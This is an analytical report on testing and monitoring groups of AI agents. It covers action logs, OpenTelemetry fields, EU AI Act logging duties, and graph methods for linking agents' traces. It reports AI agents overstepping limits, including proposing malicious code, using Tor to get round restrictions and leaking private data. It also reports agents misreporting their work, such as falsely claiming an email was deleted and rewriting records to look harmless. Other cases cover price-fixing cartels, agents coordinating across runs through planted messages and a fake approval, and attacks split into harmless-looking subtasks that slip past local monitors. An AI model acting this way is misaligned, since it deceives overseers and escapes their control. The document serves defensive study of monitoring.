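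### Two weeks with live agents

Jones and colleagues wrote their tasks in advance. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave twenty AI researchers access to a set of running agents for two weeks and asked them to find ways to break things. The agents had persistent memory, their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and their own virtual machines, where they could run commands. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The study documents eleven cases.

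Several of these cases needed only one agent and a person. A researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to keep a secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported success, but the message stayed on the provider's server. Ash also gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher. Another case involved impersonating an agent's owner, which also does not require a second agent.

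In one of the single-agent cases, the agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number still in it. A tester who treated these as two versions of the same request might have tried only the one the agent refused.

At least two of the eleven cases took place between agents. In one, agents collaborated and shared knowledge, and in another, libel passed from agent to agent. Shapira and colleagues also found that unsafe practices could spread among the agents. That is a serious problem, but it differs from a joint capability because an agent that has learned a practice from another can then carry it out alone. Interaction between the agents sometimes helped, too. Shapira and colleagues present a failed attempt to obtain the agents' configuration files as a case of agents coordinating over suspicious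 requests.

One episode involved an agent from outside the study, which no choice of test configurations would have included. Ash posted an account of the deleted email on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the researchers that someone else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which requires only one example, and did not estimate how often they happen. They also did not set out to compare groups with a single agent, so we can't determine from their cases whether any group could do more than its best member. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the agents had little opportunity during the two weeks to develop a combination on their own.

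### Group tests in system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in system cards: basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, compares teams with single agents on two benchmarks. In BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, a team of ten agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. The team also worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of ten million tokens. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent took. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published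 in September, repeats only the ProgramBench comparison, with a similar result.

Both cards report these tests under general capabilities, separately from the assessment of catastrophic risk. According to the July card, the risk assessment begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". The team results may still matter for risk, because a fivefold gain in speed could let an attack succeed before defenders respond. But the higher scores do not show that the teams could do anything one agent could not.

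The teams' design also rules out the kind of joint capability that the clinic has. All members of the ten-agent and five-agent teams ran on the same model and had the same tools. Anthropic also tested a team in which a lead agent created sub-agents, but the lead could use the task tools itself. Because no member depended on another for access, the tests could show the benefits of dividing labour but not the danger of combining separate permissions.

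In Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Fixing prices takes at least two sellers, so in a sense it is always a joint capability, but the models differed in how readily they used it.

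Researchers have done more multi-agent testing than the system cards suggest. *Survey of Multi-Agent LLM Evaluations*, posted on the forum LessWrong, identified 32 papers that evaluate groups of language-model agents. The companies that build agent products publish less. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of AI agents in which only four had their own system card. Information was most often missing on safety and on how the agents interact with their surroundings. A model's card can't fill that gap because it doesn't cover the tools and permissions a product adds.

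### Teams that behave differently from their members

Even a thorough test of what a group can do would not show what it tends to do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

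The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the programs from a team of one manager and eight coders scored about 59 percentage points lower on average than those from a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to balance limiting misinformation against getting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, while the gaps for the others were between 12 and 17 points. A tester could not have predicted these results from a model's behaviour alone or from its team's behaviour on one task.

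The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility. Team members tended to stay within their own part of the work. They tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. Statistically, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. A model labelled these behaviours from the transcripts and had to support each label with a quotation. It also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. The same behaviours explained the recommender results less well.

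Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. Teams came closest to the single agent's behaviour when one coder had authority over the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety specification for everybody. Since the models were the same, the teams had evidently been capable of building the safer program, so the gap was one of propensity. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the gaps may differ in size for other models.

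The result also matters for tests of capability. Nine agents may fail at a dangerous task because each kept to its own part, and the same nine might succeed once somebody appoints a coordinator. A tester would therefore have to vary how the group is organised as well as its tools and models, which increases the number of combinations to test.

### What tests of groups can find

Testing groups of agents can still find joint capabilities early, even if the tests don't cover every combination. These tests work best when someone already suspects a particular combination. A closure calculation can list the sets that would be dangerous if the rules are right, and knowing which agents can communicate narrows the list further. Suppose ten agents have five different tools each. There are 1,125 pairs of tools that belong to different agents, but if each agent can exchange information with only two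 others, only 250 of those pairs belong to directly linked agents. Longer chains would need separate tests, as would any new channels the agents might create.

This approach is most practical for an organisation that controls all the agents. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) restricts its guidance to that situation. Such an organisation could also report how much it had tested, using a measure NIST describes called combinatorial coverage, which is the share of possible combinations that a set of tests includes. A developer could state, for example, that its tests had included every linked pair of tools and a tenth of the triples. The figure would not cover a customer's agent added later.

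In a simulated society, developers put many agents in an artificial company or market and let them run. The agents choose what to do, so they can find combinations that nobody has listed. This is a good way to look for the effect Anthropic warns about, in which harmless quirks of individual agents add up to an unwanted result for the whole system. But the agents can combine only what the builders included. If the clinic can also publish through a newsletter and the simulation leaves it out, the agents will never find that route. They may also behave differently if they notice that the setting is artificial.

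In a staged release, a developer supplies a system to a few customers and adds more if nothing goes wrong. Only this method includes real data, other companies' agents and instructions that no tester would think to write. It can also cause real harm, though to fewer people than a full release would. A small trial may contain no example of a rare combination. If one linked group in 100,000 publishes a patient's record, a trial with 10,000 groups has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Even if a case occurs, somebody has to recognise it in the action logs. Other companies will also keep changing their agents after the trial ends.

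## What an action log records and what it leaves out

Whether anyone can recognise a rare combination in an action log depends on what the logging software kept. A log consists of entries, usually one for each tool call or message, and a complete entry would have about ten fields. This one covers the moment when the clinic's records agent saves a file in the shared folder:

| Field | Example | Use to an investigator |
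|---|---|---|
| Agent | Records agent | Identifies whose abilities were in use |
| Run | R1 | Separates this job from the agent's other jobs |
| Parent run | None (a doctor's request started it) | Connects a sub-agent to its orchestrator |
| Time | 3 November, 09:12:31 | Puts actions in order |
| Tool | `save_file` | Gives the kind of action |
| Arguments | File name and full text | Show what the agent asked for |
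| Result | Saved | Shows whether the action worked |
| Objects read and written | Wrote `letter.txt`, version 1 | Connects runs that used the same object |
| Permissions used | Records account, write access to the folder | Shows what access the action relied on |
| Model version | Exact version of the model | Lets a tester repeat the run on the same model |

Objects need their own field because the arguments don't always name them. If an agent runs a script, the only argument may be the script's name, even though the script opens fifty files.

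The permissions field covers only the permissions an agent used, but to show that a capability is joint, an investigator has to know what each agent lacked. The entry above shows that the records agent could write to the folder, but not that it was unable to post to the public site. To find that out, the investigator needs a copy of the clinic's access settings as they stood on 3 November.

### Eight entries from the clinic

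Here is an invented extract from the clinic's log, with the less important fields left out. R1 and R2 are runs of the records agent, and W1 is a run of the web agent.

| No. | Time | Run | Tool | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:12:05 | R1 | `read_record` | Read patient 4471 | Text of the record |
| 2 | 09:12:31 | R1 | `save_file` | Wrote `letter.txt`, version 1 | Saved |
| 3 | 09:13:02 | R2 | `read_record` | Read patient 2096 | Text of the record |
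| 4 | 09:20:00 | W1 | `list_files` | Read the folder's contents | `hours.txt`, `letter.txt` |
| 5 | 09:20:04 | W1 | `get_file` | Read `hours.txt`, version 5 | Opening hours |
| 6 | 09:20:09 | W1 | `post_page` | Wrote news page, version 88 | Published |
| 7 | 09:20:15 | W1 | `get_file` | Read `letter.txt`, version 1 | Text of the record |
| 8 | 09:20:21 | W1 | `post_page` | Wrote news page, version 89 | Published |

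Patient 4471's record reached the public site through entries 1, 2, 7 and 8. The object field links the two agents, since entries 2 and 7 name the same version of the same file. Within each run, matching text links the entries. The result of entry 1 reappears in the arguments of entry 2, and the result of entry 7 reappears in those of entry 8. The parent-run field doesn't link the two runs, because a doctor's request started R1 and a timer started W1, so they have no parent in common.

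Small omissions from the log would hide all this. Without file names, the log would show only that a records agent saved something and a web agent opened something, which is routine. Without version numbers, an investigator could not rule out that somebody had replaced the letter with a harmless notice before 09:20. If the log left out the text, entries 1 and 2 would show only that the agent opened a patient's record and saved a file 26 seconds later. If it also left out the run identities, an investigator could not tell whether the same run had done both.

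### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does. It calls the record of one operation a span. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation name, `execute_tool`, and the type of error if the call failed. It recommends adding the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Arguments and results are optional, with a warning that both may contain sensitive information. There is no standard field for the permissions an agent used or the objects it wrote.

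A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's identifier, name and version, and a conversation identifier. It also has separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered, which is useful when a provider runs several versions under one name. The tool-call span does not repeat the agent's identity, so an investigator has to follow a link to the parent span to find it. If the parent span is lost, the agent that made the tool call may be unknown.

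Another field identifies the data source an agent used, such as a document collection. OpenTelemetry advises using the AI system's own name for the source rather than the storage system's, so the clinic's two agents could record the same folder under different names. Matching on this field would then fail to connect them.

With the default settings, the clinic's log would contain the tool names in order, from `read_record` to `post_page`, but not the file name or any text. The same sequence would appear on days when nothing went wrong. If the log also recorded arguments, `letter.txt` would appear in entries 2 and 7. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that tool arguments have a different structure every time, so a search program would still need to be told where each tool puts its file names. According to the newsletter TinyFish,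 the agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits.

The conventions are still unfinished. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, calls them an emerging vocabulary and advises developers to track versions. OpenTelemetry tells existing logging software to keep using the older version by default, so two agents' logs may use different field names. Some products already follow the conventions. According to Honeycomb, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fills in several of the standard fields itself, including the conversation, the requested model and the tool name.

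### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some logging compulsory for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and certain systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation that uses it monitor its operation (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

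The Act does not specify which fields an agent's log must have. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, gives a minimum list that includes the start and end of each use and the people involved in oversight, but in the Act that list applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

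None of these duties applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26, but it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other EU law protects people equally well. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

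The clinic's agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories, since they file notes and post pages rather than diagnose patients. Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 concerns that system's own events and does not require two providers to use matching identifiers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* makes the related criticism that, when people and AI share work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight.

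### Actions that never reach the log

Logging software records only the channels connected to it. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging by hand for any tool calls that automatic logging does not cover, and a call they forget leaves no entry. Agents with a browser or a command line can also open channels that nobody planned for, such as a comment in shared code or a post on a public website. If the clinic's records agent ran a script that copied a file to another server, the log would have an entry for the script but none for the copying.

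Part of the sequence may also be in another organisation's log. If an outside company ran the clinic's web agent, the clinic would have entries 1 to 3, which show its agent saving a letter, and the company would have entries 4 to 8, which show its agent posting a file from a customer's folder. How easily they could combine the two logs depends on how they govern their agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can impose a single log format. Organisations that deploy agents under agreed rules could include log-sharing in those rules. On the open internet, no central authority can require log-sharing.

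Even if a company hands over its log, that may not settle the matter. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, argues that most agent logs are the operator's own account, stored in the operator's database, so an outsider has to trust the operator to trust the log.

### Samples and summaries

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces, which is a much bigger problem for finding combinations than for measuring how a single agent behaves. Suppose a company keeps each trace with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. It will keep both traces from a two-agent combination only 1% of the time, and all three from a three-agent combination 0.1% of the time. If ten linked pairs in a million published a patient's record, the company could expect to hold an average of 0.1 complete cases.

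Keeping 10% of whole linked groups would preserve one case on average. But R1 and W1 became linked only when the web agent opened the letter, almost eight minutes after the records agent had saved it. By then the software may already have discarded R1. OpenTelemetry's conventions allow sampling decisions when a span begins, before the tool has returned anything. Keeping only suspicious entries would not solve the problem either, because saving a letter for a doctor is not suspicious.

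Accurate summaries can still omit the connection between R1 and W1. For example, they could describe R1 as "prepared a letter for a doctor" and W1 as "updated the news page".

Full records allow a later search for something that nobody was looking for at the time. After four incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is a useful check on the search, but four cases are too few to show how many it might have missed. If Anthropic had kept only summaries without web addresses, the first scan would have had few signs of internet access to find.

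### Records an agent can change

An agent with write access to its log storage can delete or rewrite entry 2. It might do this without any plan to deceive. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs along with other files. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also involved altered records.

One defence against tampering is to include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If an entry is changed or deleted, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches. But an agent that can rewrite the whole file can recompute every fingerprint, so the operator also has to keep a recent one somewhere the agent can't reach. A simpler defence is to have the harness send each entry straight to a separate machine that the agent can't access.

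Other systems also keep records. Even if both agents' logs had disappeared, the clinic's file server could show that the web agent's account downloaded `letter.txt` at 09:20:15, and the web server could show when the news page changed. In *Agents of Chaos*, the email provider's server still held the message that the agent Ash claimed to have deleted. For an encrypted connection, network logs typically show the destination, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. However, they cover channels that the agent's own log misses, because the traffic passes through the network whichever tool the agent used.

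### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, a network record of this kind exposed serious misbehaviour by agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing seven models in 122 runs of simulated hacking challenges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

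On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed the transcripts of the full set of runs, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI has found no resulting harm.

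Nobody was reading the transcripts as the agents worked, so the problem came to light through the alert. The transcripts were still needed to explain it, because the traffic did not reveal the agent's purpose. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that general monitoring caught it after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that year's incidents at several AI organisations.

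AISI was also somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor to get round some of GitHub's network restrictions. The agents had permission to use the internet, so an ordinary connection to GitHub, which hosted the project, might not have set off an alert.

The transcripts also showed contact between runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper in which an agent also leaves a fake approval of a code change for the next agent to read. The runs shared information through GitHub, which belonged to another company. Within AISI's own records, an investigator could connect the runs only through the pages and accounts that one agent had created and another had used.

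The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. The current version of the public page could have misled anyone relying on it, but AISI had transcripts of what the agent had done. AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems, which is some reason to trust the transcripts.

Sharing accounts is not in itself a joint capability. The first agent set up its accounts without help, so the later agents may only have saved time. To find out, someone would have to compare the later agents with agents that had no access to the leftover material.

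### The costs of full logging

OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Its stated reasons are the cost of storage, legal requirements, and the need to control access to users' data separately from access to operational data.

Storage costs depend heavily on whether a log stores the same text repeatedly. If a run has 200 steps and each adds five kilobytes of text, storing each piece once takes one megabyte. But a model typically receives the whole history again at every step, and a log that keeps the full input each time takes about 100 megabytes. At a million runs a day for six months, the totals are about 180 terabytes and 18,000 terabytes. OpenTelemetry also lets logging software truncate long messages, which saves space but may cut out the passage that connects two agents.

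Privacy is harder to protect. In the clinic's example, a full log would hold patient 4471's record four times, in entries 1, 2, 7 and 8. Staff who need the log to fix the website could read the record, and a thief could steal it. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the Act. When several organisations are involved, confidentiality is also an obstacle, since one company's log may contain another's source code or legal advice. Pooling logs would make combinations easier to find, but it would also put every organisation's confidential information in one place for attackers to target.

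For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only references to it in the log. This suits the search for joint capabilities well, because the fields that connect one agent to another (agent and run identities, times and object versions) take little space. An investigator could search those fields across every run and ask for the text only when a linked group looked dangerous. The clinic could also keep a fingerprint of each text, computed with a secret key. Matching fingerprints would show that two agents had handled identical text without revealing it, but they would miss copies that differed by even one word.

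Even the small fields can be sensitive, because a file name may include a patient's name and illness. The clinic would also have to decide how long to keep the text. If it deleted the text after 30 days, in April it could still show that the web agent had opened a file saved in February, but it might not be able to tell whether the file had contained a patient's record.

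## Linking the logs of separate agents

The clinic's web agent posts pages all day, and its trace may look much the same whether or not one of those pages came from a patient's file. A local monitor, which sees one step or one agent's trace at a time, may therefore have little evidence to distinguish the two cases. A joint monitor sees the traces of a linked group together, but someone first has to determine which traces belong in the group.

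### The limit on local monitors

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a local monitor sees *x* in a harmless case, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that it sees *x* in a dangerous one. The monitor flags *x* with some probability φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. Its recall, the share of dangerous cases it flags, is the sum of φ(*x*)*Q*(*x*) over everything it might see. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is the sum of φ(*x*)*P*(*x*). Subtracting one from the other gives

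recall − false positive rate = Σ φ(*x*) [*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)]

The sum is largest if the monitor always flags *x* when *Q*(*x*) is greater than *P*(*x*) and never flags it otherwise. It then equals the total of the positive differences, which is the definition of the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*. For every monitor, then,

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose that a monitor sees only how many pages the web agent posts in each run:

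| Pages posted | Harmless cases | Dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 7% |

The two positive differences are two percentage points each, so the distance is 0.04. A monitor that flags every run with two or more pages reaches the limit, flagging 34% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones. If the clinic can accept false alarms in only 1% of harmless cases, the bound limits recall to 5%. The monitor can reach at most 1.4%, by flagging a random fifth of the runs with three or more pages.

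The bound holds for every φ, so a larger model or more training data can't beat it. The monitor needs more information. Suppose the records agent saves a file under one of 1,000 equally common names, and the web agent opens a file with a name from the same set. The two names always match in dangerous cases, but in harmless cases they are unrelated and match only once in 1,000 times. Every name is equally common in both kinds of case, so a monitor can't distinguish them from either name alone. A monitor that has both names can flag the matches, with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

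In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) prove the same bound (Proposition 1). They also consider a monitor that raises an alarm if any step looks suspicious. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless case with 20 steps sets off an alarm 18% of the time. If each step looks exactly the same in dangerous cases as in harmless ones, recall can't exceed 20%. But faint clues can add up, so with a distance of 0.04 at every step, the limit on recall rises to 100%, which rules nothing out.

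In Hu and Wang's experiments, several agents each contributed part of a result that was harmful only when assembled. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random dangerous case a higher score than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the supplied detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 when the separate parts still contained clues. Its score fell to about 0.50 once each part resembled ordinary traffic, and joining the parts into one long text didn't help. A monitor that checked whether the parts fitted together as a single object scored 1.000.

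A second experiment gave less clear results. A monitor trained only on harmless examples scored 0.874 on average when it saw the assembled result, but it caught only 25% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. The wider view wasn't necessary in this test, because a local monitor that looked for computer code in each part separated attacks from harmless cases perfectly. In a further test, a monitor that had all the parts but could not interpret the form they were in stopped none of 50 attacks, so a wider view is not always sufficient either. The main experiments used only three parts, and the harmful result was a program, so other kinds of harm may be easier or harder to detect.

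### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Local monitoring had the same weakness in the GTG-1002 campaign, in which Claude passed harmless-looking subtasks to other Claude agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. A monitor that judged each task separately would have missed this pattern, which is visible only across many requests. Investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. The sub-agents all ran on Claude, so dividing the work among them may have done more to hide its purpose than to extend what one agent could do. The case is therefore better evidence of the need to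 link logs than of a joint capability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the same way of operating has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

### From separate logs to one graph

Security investigators had to connect scattered records long before AI agents existed, because an intruder usually moves through several programs and files. They often use a provenance graph, which is built from the operating system's records of basic operations such as reading and writing a file (*Minos*, 2026). Its points are programs and files, and its arrows show how one depends on another. An investigator who finds a suspicious event can follow the arrows backwards to look for its cause.

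The same method works for agents if the points are runs, messages and versions of objects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add the agents' goals, memory and decisions in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. They note that the log entry for a deleted file looks the same whether the agent deleted it because its user asked or because it read a malicious instruction.

Suppose that an outside company now runs the clinic's web agent. R5 and R7 are runs of the records agent, R6 is a sub-agent that R5 started, and W4 is a run of the web agent. The relevant entries, with the less important fields left out, are in two logs:

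| Entry | Log | Time | Run | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Clinic | 10:02:10 | R5 | Read | Record of patient 3310 |
| b | Clinic | 10:02:40 | R5 | Sent to R6 | Message 1 |
| c | Clinic | 10:02:41 | R6 | Received from R5 | Message 1 |
| d | Clinic | 10:03:05 | R6 | Wrote | `summary.txt`, version 1 |
| e | Clinic | 10:03:30 | R7 | Wrote | `jobs.txt`, version 58 |
| f | Company | 09:58:30 | W4 | Read | `client-17/jobs.txt`, version 58 |
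| g | Company | 09:58:42 | W4 | Read | `client-17/summary.txt`, version 1 |
| h | Company | 09:58:50 | W4 | Wrote | News page, version 102 |

The linking program starts by matching identities. It needs a list of equivalent names to match the company's `client-17` to the clinic's shared folder. Agents can also appear under several names. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that a sub-agent appears as an outside party in the orchestrator's trace, while the orchestrator appears as the user in the sub-agent's own trace. Once the program has matched the two, every message between them appears twice, once as sent and once as received. Entries b and c are one such message, so the program merges them.

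It then draws an arrow from each parent run to its children, here from R5 to R6. An orchestrator's trace contains every request it sent, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls it the natural place to watch. But an operator can monitor only the systems it controls. If a customer's own software divides up the work and sends the pieces to a model from different accounts, the model's developer has the children's traces but not the parent's.

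Next, the program connects each write to every later read of the same version. R6 wrote version 1 of `summary.txt` and W4 read it, so the program draws an arrow from R6 to W4. It draws another from R7 to W4 because of `jobs.txt`. An agent's long-term memory also counts as an object. Li and colleagues warn that harmful text can enter memory in one session without breaking any rule, then affect what the agent does in another. A program that linked only direct messages would miss this connection between sessions.

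These arrows show only that information could have passed. W4 read two files before it changed the news page, and either could have supplied the text. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) narrows down the source within a single agent's trace by recording, for each argument of a tool call, whether its value came from the user's prompt or from particular earlier calls. With such a record, the investigator could see that the page's text came from `summary.txt`. The method works best for copied values, because a model may also act on something it read without repeating any of it.

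### Ordering events when clocks disagree

According to the logged times, W4 read `summary.txt` more than four minutes before R6 wrote it, so a program that relied on timestamps would discard the most important link in the log.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, shows how to put events in order without comparing clocks. One event happened before another if any of these rules implies it:

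1. Both events belong to the same process, and the first comes earlier in that process.
2. The first event is the sending of a message, and the second is the receipt of that message.
3. A chain of such steps leads from the first event to the second.

Two events are concurrent if the rules don't order them, which means neither can have affected the other through the recorded messages. In agent logs, a run takes the place of a process, writing a version of a file counts as sending a message, and reading that version counts as receiving it.

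The rules put a, b, c, d, g and h in that order. They also put e before f, and f before g. R7 wrote version 58 of `jobs.txt` at 10:03:30 by the clinic's clock, and W4 read it at 09:58:30 by the company's clock, so the company's clock must be at least five minutes behind the clinic's. Entries a and e are concurrent, even though the clinic's clock shows a time for both. No chain leads from R5's reading of the patient's record to R7's change to `jobs.txt`, so the record can't have reached version 58 by any recorded route. The order would not show a route that is missing from the logs.

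A program can store part of this order in numbers, which Lamport calls logical clocks. It gives each event a number one higher than the highest among the events immediately before it. Entries a to d get 1 to 4, e gets 1, f gets 2, g gets 5 and h gets 6. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. The reverse doesn't hold, since e has a lower number than d but the two are concurrent. The program still has to look for a chain to check whether information could have passed between two events.

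### Cutting the graph into groups

The simplest way to form linked groups is to put two runs together whenever a path of arrows joins them, regardless of the arrows' direction. R5, R6, R7 and W4 then form one group. A joint monitor that reads this group can follow patient 3310's record from entry a through `summary.txt` to the news page. R7 played no part in moving the record, but including one extra run does little harm.

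If nobody had told the program what `client-17` meant, however, it would have grouped R5 with R6 and left W4 on its own. The patient's record would then be in one group and the public page in the other, so no joint monitor could find the sequence in either. Longer sequences are easier to miss because the program has to find every link. If it finds each link with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it will recover all five links in a chain of six runs only 77% of the time.

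The opposite error comes from objects that all the agents use. `jobs.txt` is a to-do list that every run reads when it starts and updates when it finishes. If the clinic's agents make 5,000 runs a day, the list joins all of them into one group with about 12.5 million pairs of runs. That group would contain nearly every patient record the agents read that day and every page they posted, so it would be no more useful than the unsorted log.

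A modest increase in false links can suddenly make the groups useless. If false links fall at random and each run has an average of half a false link, the groups stay small. If the average is two false links per run, a standard result about random graphs implies that about 80% of all runs end up in a single group.

### Time windows and weighted links

One remedy is to link a write only to reads that follow it within a set time window. A short window removes many false links but misses slow sequences. In the earlier extract from the clinic's log, almost eight minutes passed between R1 saving a patient's letter and W1 opening it, so a five-minute window would have missed the link. A month-long window would find it, along with thousands of irrelevant links.

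The program also has to limit the time that a whole group can span, or the number of links it can follow from a starting point, because a time window on each link doesn't limit the size of a group. At 5,000 runs a day, a new run starts every 17 seconds on average. Even with a five-minute window, the to-do list would link each run to the next, and the chain would continue all day.

Another remedy is to give less weight to links through common objects. Cheng, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *KAIROS*, combine weights with time windows to detect intrusions. Their system divides a computer's activity into windows of 15 minutes. In each one, it looks for files, programs and connections that took part in an unexpected event and are also rare. It measures rarity as

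ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1))

where *N* is the number of windows and *N*ᵥ is the number in which the object appeared. With 1,000 windows, a new file scores 6.9 and a file that appeared in 999 of them scores 0. The system joins windows that share a suspicious object, however far apart they are, and so it can follow an intruder who returns days later.

The system then looks for communities, which are sets of points with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. It uses only the unexpected events and gives the most unexpected ones the most weight. In one test, about 3,100 of 32.4 million log entries came from a simulated attack. The system produced a summary with 20 points and 29 arrows, which an investigator could read in minutes. The summary missed some of the attacker's activity but closely matched the known course of the attack.

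In the clinic, a rarity weight would keep the link through `summary.txt` and drop the one through `jobs.txt`, leaving R5, R6 and W4 in one group and R7 in another. But if R6 had written the patient's details into the to-do list instead, the weight would have removed the link that mattered. Treating each line of the list as a separate object would avoid this, because few runs would share any one line. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) applies rarity to relationships and roles rather than single objects. For example, the clinic's web agent routinely reads the shared folder, but it should rarely open a file that came from a patient's record. The paper's method also carries findings about a possible attack from one time window to the next.

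Dividing a graph into communities can separate the runs that together form a joint capability. The clinic's records runs have many links with each other, and so do its web runs, but a single file may connect the two sets. A program that divides a graph where links are sparse will tend to cut that connection. The system that Cheng and colleagues describe is less prone to this because it discards ordinary events first, but a joint capability may consist entirely of ordinary events.

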